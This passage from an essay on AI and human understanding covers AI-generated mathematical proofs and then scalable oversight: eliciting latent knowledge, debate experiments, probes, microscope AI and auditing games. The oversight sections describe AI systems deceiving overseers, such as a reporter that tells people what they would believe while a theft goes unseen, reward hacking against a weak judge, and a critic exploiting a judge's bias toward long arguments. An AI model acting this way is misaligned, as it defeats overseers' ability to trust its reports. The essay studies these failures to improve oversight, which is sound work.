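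They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose in general. That argument is about the hardest possible texts, so it is weak evidence about whether someone could match up these two.

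The mismatch resembles Claude's explanation of how it added numbers, which described a valid method that it had not used. Mathematicians could still learn from OpenAI's paper even if the Lean proof uses a different argument, as long as the paper's own argument is sound. They have to check the paper's argument separately, because the computer checked only the Lean proof.

### When nobody understands the proof

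If both versions are correct, mathematicians would know that the theorem is true but might still have no idea why. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior academic who found a solution to one of his favourite problems among OpenAI's manuscripts. He said the paper was so unintelligible that a journal editor would have put it "straight into the bin".

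One of the claimed results shows how much people can miss if they have a result but don't understand its proof. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, says that all the important zeros of a certain function have a real part of exactly ½. OpenAI's model has produced a claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote that a human who did this would win an "instant Fields Medal". If the proof is right, everyone can use the result. But someone who understood the proof could also explain where 7/8 comes from, and whether the same method might reach ¾ or can't improve on 7/8. De Regt and Dieks have this kind of consequence in mind, and checking the proof by computer doesn't provide it.

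Many mathematicians regard that sort of understanding as the purpose of their work. William Thurston, a Fields medalist quoted in Boston Review, said that what mathematicians accomplish is "to advance human understanding of mathematics". *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls theorems and proofs the residue of this work and human understanding its product. In September, 25 leading mathematicians made a similar point in an open letter. They called solving problems a "tool and proxy" for insight and warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions new ideas need, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, went further after the October release. It rejected OpenAI's claim that the results advance mathematics, in a statement reported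 in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

That last position seems too strong. People who know that a statement is true can stop looking for exceptions and build on it. A counterexample can be even more useful, because it shows people exactly where their expectations went wrong. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof has already inspired further work, though the company has an interest in saying so.

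The critics are right that understanding doesn't follow automatically. Somebody has to read the proof, find the idea in it, and explain that idea to others. The mathematician David Bessis asks in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) what incentive people will have to do this once the credit for the solution has gone to a machine. His own experience suggests that much work may remain. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he recalls a theorem he knew was true as soon as he thought of it. The hard part had been sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state.

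Secrecy can prevent people from even starting that work. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe particles, is mathematically sound. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so mathematicians who haven't seen it have only the company's word that the theory is sound.

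Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 of a different danger, that AI tools can produce illusions of understanding. Scientists may believe they can explain more than they can. They may also believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. The knot project's method, for instance, works only where researchers can generate large sets of examples, which rules out many good questions.

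A fluent summary of a machine's proof could easily create the first illusion. Researchers could test for it by asking readers to judge, without checking, which of several altered versions of the theorem are still true. A reader who understood the knot theorem would know that the injectivity radius can't simply be dropped, while one who had only read a clear summary might get this wrong and feel just as confident.

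If a model could use the idea behind one of its proofs to solve quite different problems, it would come close to what Krenn and colleagues call an agent of understanding. People would then have more reason to learn that particular idea. They might eventually prove the same theorems another way, as the three premises allow, but learning the model's idea could save them years.

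## Does oversight require knowing what the system knows?

A scientist can misread an AI system and still discover something true about knots or proteins, because she can test her idea on the knots or proteins themselves. This doesn't carry over easily to oversight, where people want to judge how the system itself will behave, so an idea about it is useful only if it fits.

Overseers often have a narrower goal than learning what the system knows, such as deciding whether to accept one answer or approve one plan. They might be able to decide without learning any of the system's concepts, as long as they can check the answer. A thought experiment about a burglary shows what can go wrong when they can't.

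### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The vault has a camera and too many moving parts for a person to operate well. A network called the predictor takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, then predicts what the camera will show. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions predicted to produce such videos.

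Suppose a plan leads to a video of the diamond on its pedestal. The diamond may really be there, or a thief may have tampered with the camera and taken it. A person who sees only the video can't tell which. But the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so its activations presumably contain the information that the diamond is gone. Getting a system to report such information is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*.

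The owner of the vault only needs an honest answer about whether the diamond is still there. If the answer is no, she can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. A solution would therefore let her oversee the system without learning its concepts, but it would require a reliable translation from the predictor's terms into hers. ARC calls learning that translation the core difficulty.

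### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions. People train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is in the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

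| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves an undetectable fake | No | Yes |

People can't label the last case correctly, so they can't use it to choose between the reporters. If they label it anyway, they will answer yes and train the reporter to be a human simulator. The chess learner with eight labels faced the same problem, but here people provide the labels and the machine has to generalise from them.

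Christiano and colleagues look for better training data. One person could stage thefts and label them herself, since she knows what she did. Suppose she can think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software and exploits one of them. An observer who considers only three of the others will miss the theft, so a reporter that copies this observer will give wrong answers in training. But a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses will pass, and it will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

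They then suppose that AI assistants help people do science until human understanding catches up with the predictor's. This would be concept acquisition on a huge scale. But training a network may be a much cheaper way to gain predictive ability than doing science. A future version of AlphaFold, for example, might cost far less to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does.

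If people instead adopted whichever model of the world makes the best predictions, that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. They would then have the machine's knowledge but still be unable to answer the question they care about.

These are worst-case arguments. ARC rejects a method if it can describe a plausible case in which the method fails, however unlikely that case is. The arguments are a good reason not to treat any of these methods as a guarantee, but they don't show that a real reporter would probably become a human simulator.

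### What feedback can and cannot settle

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the evaluator's feedback is always correct in training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method treats all systems that perform optimally in training as equally good, it may produce one that gives the answers the evaluator would approve. If instead the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and those mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, every optimal system will give the answers the evaluator would approve.

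The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty but doesn't show how often training would go wrong. Real training methods also favour some solutions over others, though nobody knows whether they favour honest ones. The theorem covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out methods that use the system's internals. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the worry that the system's model of the world might have no diamond in it.

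*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a more hopeful condition: feedback on the cases people understand is enough if those cases vary enough. A small example shows how this works. Suppose a reporter's answer is

answer = a × (diamond present) + b × (diamond visible)

where each feature is 1 or 0, and 1 means yes. If the diamond is always both present and visible or neither, training establishes only that a + b = 1. One crude fake that people recognise, with the diamond absent but apparently visible, shows that b = 0, and therefore that a = 1.

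A shortcut could rely on "a person would conclude that the diamond is present" instead of "diamond visible". In every case people understand, this feature has the same value as "diamond present", so no such case can separate the two. Varied training cases can therefore rule out many bad shortcuts, but they can't rule out the human simulator if the network represents human opinion as a separate feature.

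*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying reliability, so that it can later respond as it would to an ideal evaluator. This might bring out knowledge that the model doesn't normally report, but it might also produce fabricated answers that even a very well-informed person would accept.

Inspecting a system's activations can also provide evidence of what it knows. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Mallen and Belrose trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted a linear probe using only prompts without "Bob". On prompts with "Bob", the probe could recover correct answers from the models' activations even though the models' outputs were wrong. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the correct answers. For a question that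 nobody can answer, they would have no direct way to tell whether the probe had found the truth or something that usually correlates with it.

### Whether networks use human concepts

Translation would be easier if networks used much the same concepts as people, and AI safety researchers have argued on online forums about whether they do. One example is the concept of a tree. A network that predicts human behaviour benefits more from learning how people decide whether something is a tree, including that a good imitation fools them, than from learning what really is a tree. So a network could contain a human concept that is still the wrong one for oversight.

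Asking for the "actual" tree may not help either. Someone sitting beside a computer that simulates a forest molecule by molecule would know exactly what you mean when you ask how many trees there are, but she would still have to work out which molecules belong to a tree.

More optimistic researchers reply that some concepts may be so useful that people and machines both arrive at them. Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, has suggested that their concepts become clearer as they improve, up to about human level, and become alien only beyond that. He found a more advanced image-recognition network, InceptionV1, easier to interpret than the earlier AlexNet. If he is right, people could understand moderately superhuman systems and use them to help oversee stronger ones. AlphaZero partly supports this view, since researchers found many human chess ideas in its network but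 couldn't explain most of the patterns in its later layers.

Another reply is that ordinary human concepts, though flawed, might be good enough for a system used to help people build a safer successor. The person who raised the tree example agreed that this was plausible, but said the worry was about systems far beyond human ability.

### Learning from a network without deploying it

Olah has also promoted an idea called *microscope AI*. Researchers would train a network to predict some kind of data, study its internals to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves, without ever letting the network act in the world. For example, linguists would extract the knowledge of language stored in a network like Google Translate's, rather than use the network to translate.

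If this worked, it would avoid much of the oversight problem, because there would be no AI agent to oversee. Goodfire's study of DNA fragment length in Alzheimer's disease is a modest example of the method.

Microscope AI, a plan to use human knowledge in place of AI agents, depends on concept acquisition because once people stop using the network, they have only what they learned from it. Misreading the network might occasionally lead to a useful idea, but the plan can't rely on that. It would also lose abilities that depend on sheer computation, such as AlphaZero's search, however well people understood the network.

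Olah himself thinks microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents, although a developer with a large lead might be able to use them for some time. Others worry that training could be dangerous even if nobody deploys the network, because what researchers read in its internals might manipulate them. Another concern is that understanding networks better will help developers build more powerful ones. Olah expects some of this but thinks the benefits will outweigh it.

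### Judging a claim without sharing the knowledge

Many researchers hope that people can judge a system's claims without learning what it knows. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. The judge only has to recognise a flaw in an argument when the other side points it out, not find it alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and related methods in five experiments with 507 people. The experiments covered scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true statement and a false one. Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the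 debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). They did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer.

Those percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give the final score a rough 95% confidence interval of 48 to 68%. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but the judges may still have been no more accurate than guessing. Several judges using a weighted vote did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

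In another experiment, Carro and colleagues asked judges about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 1.0), so there is little evidence that the judges learned anything general about the topic. They may not need general knowledge if they only have to decide the case in front of them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A judge that couldn't write a program can still run it on an input that the critic says will break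 it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that judges need to know at least enough to check an objection.

Developers would also want to use a judge's verdicts to train the system, which would reward the system for exploiting the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards rose while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

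The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain real errors. Kenton and colleagues could detect the problem because they had the correct answers, which overseers won't have for the questions where they most need debate.

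### Checks with a known chance of failure

A judge can rely less on persuasion if she can test the claim herself. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person can accept a claim based on such tests, without seeing the model's internals. They call this "verifiability without transparency".

One of their examples is a claim that C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. Multiplying the tables by hand would take a long time. Instead, a person can choose a random list r of zeros and ones and check whether

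A(Br) = Cr

If C is wrong, each random list reveals the error with a probability of at least ½. If the person makes no mistakes, a wrong answer therefore passes five independent tests with a probability of at most (½)⁵, or about 3%. Mistakes can also lead her to reject a correct answer. If she carries out each test correctly 98% of the time and rejects the claim after a single failure, a correct answer has about a 90% chance of passing all five.

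Some checks are less powerful than this. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, checking five at random has only about a 5% chance of finding the problem. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their method with people, so we don't know how reliably someone tired or inexpert would carry out the checks.

The checks also have to be outside the system's control. The conference organiser compares the schedule with fixed records, and a mathematician can use a computer to check a proof. But the vault's owner has only a camera, which the system's plan may have compromised. The claim that the system would never deceive us is even harder to check, because it covers situations that haven't arisen yet.

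Christiano and colleagues argue that even a perfect form of debate wouldn't solve their worst case, because explaining what the predictor had learned might take the debaters an unreasonable amount of effort. This matters less when people can check the consequences of the predictor's knowledge, as they can for much of code and mathematics.

### Talking to models and looking inside them

Kim and colleagues take a middle position. In 2025, they proposed models that teach people through conversation, to help people "keep up" as AI systems become more capable. They judged that most advanced models at the time did not consistently show severe, overt deception and that their knowledge was not yet mostly superhuman. They saw this as a good time to learn from models, before either changed. They also worry that people without technical training could be excluded by a technology they can't understand.

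Some researchers recommend inspection for high-stakes uses in which a model might deceive people. Inspection aims to be more complete than conversation, which covers only the topics that come up and can easily miss a rare but dangerous behaviour. Some researchers have tested their inspection tools with an auditing game. One person secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another person has to find the change without seeing the network's mistakes.

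Altering a model's internals during the conversation, as Kim and colleagues suggest, might still expose a deceptive model, because its answers would have to stay consistent with evidence that the researchers could see for themselves. ARC considered a related idea, training a reporter to give consistent answers across many situations, but objected that a dishonest reporter could learn to be consistent too. Changing the internals makes the test harder to pass, but only if researchers understand the results well enough to notice a contradiction.

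Neel Nanda, one of Kim's co-authors, said in a forum discussion that his priority was still inspecting models that might be deceptive. He supported dialogue partly because asking a model is the obvious first step and often solves a problem without more elaborate tools. He also saw a danger that giving models a better understanding of human psychology could make them better at deceiving people.

Another participant questioned whether keeping up would prevent people from gradually losing control to AI systems. People may understand that they are handing over too many decisions and do it anyway because their competitors are. One reply was that dialogue could still help by narrowing the gap between what AI systems do and what people understand. That seems right, but although dialogue would support human control, it wouldn't remove the competitive incentives.

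### What each purpose requires

To judge a claim she can check, a person needs a test that she can carry out reliably and that the system can't influence. She doesn't need the system's concepts or even a new skill. Debate can help by showing her what to test.

People who work with a cooperative system also need to anticipate what it will do. They can learn this by interacting with it, as long as what they learn improves their predictions of the system as well as their own performance. Their reasoning doesn't have to match the system's internals to predict its behavior, but predictions based on familiar cases may fail in new ones.

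If the system might deceive people about things they can't check, they need evidence about its internals. Getting that evidence can require much less than learning the system's concepts. The vault's owner needs good evidence that the reporter's answer comes from the predictor's information about the diamond, but she doesn't need to know the physics behind the theft.

Concept acquisition itself is necessary when people want to use a system's own knowledge without the system, as with microscope AI.
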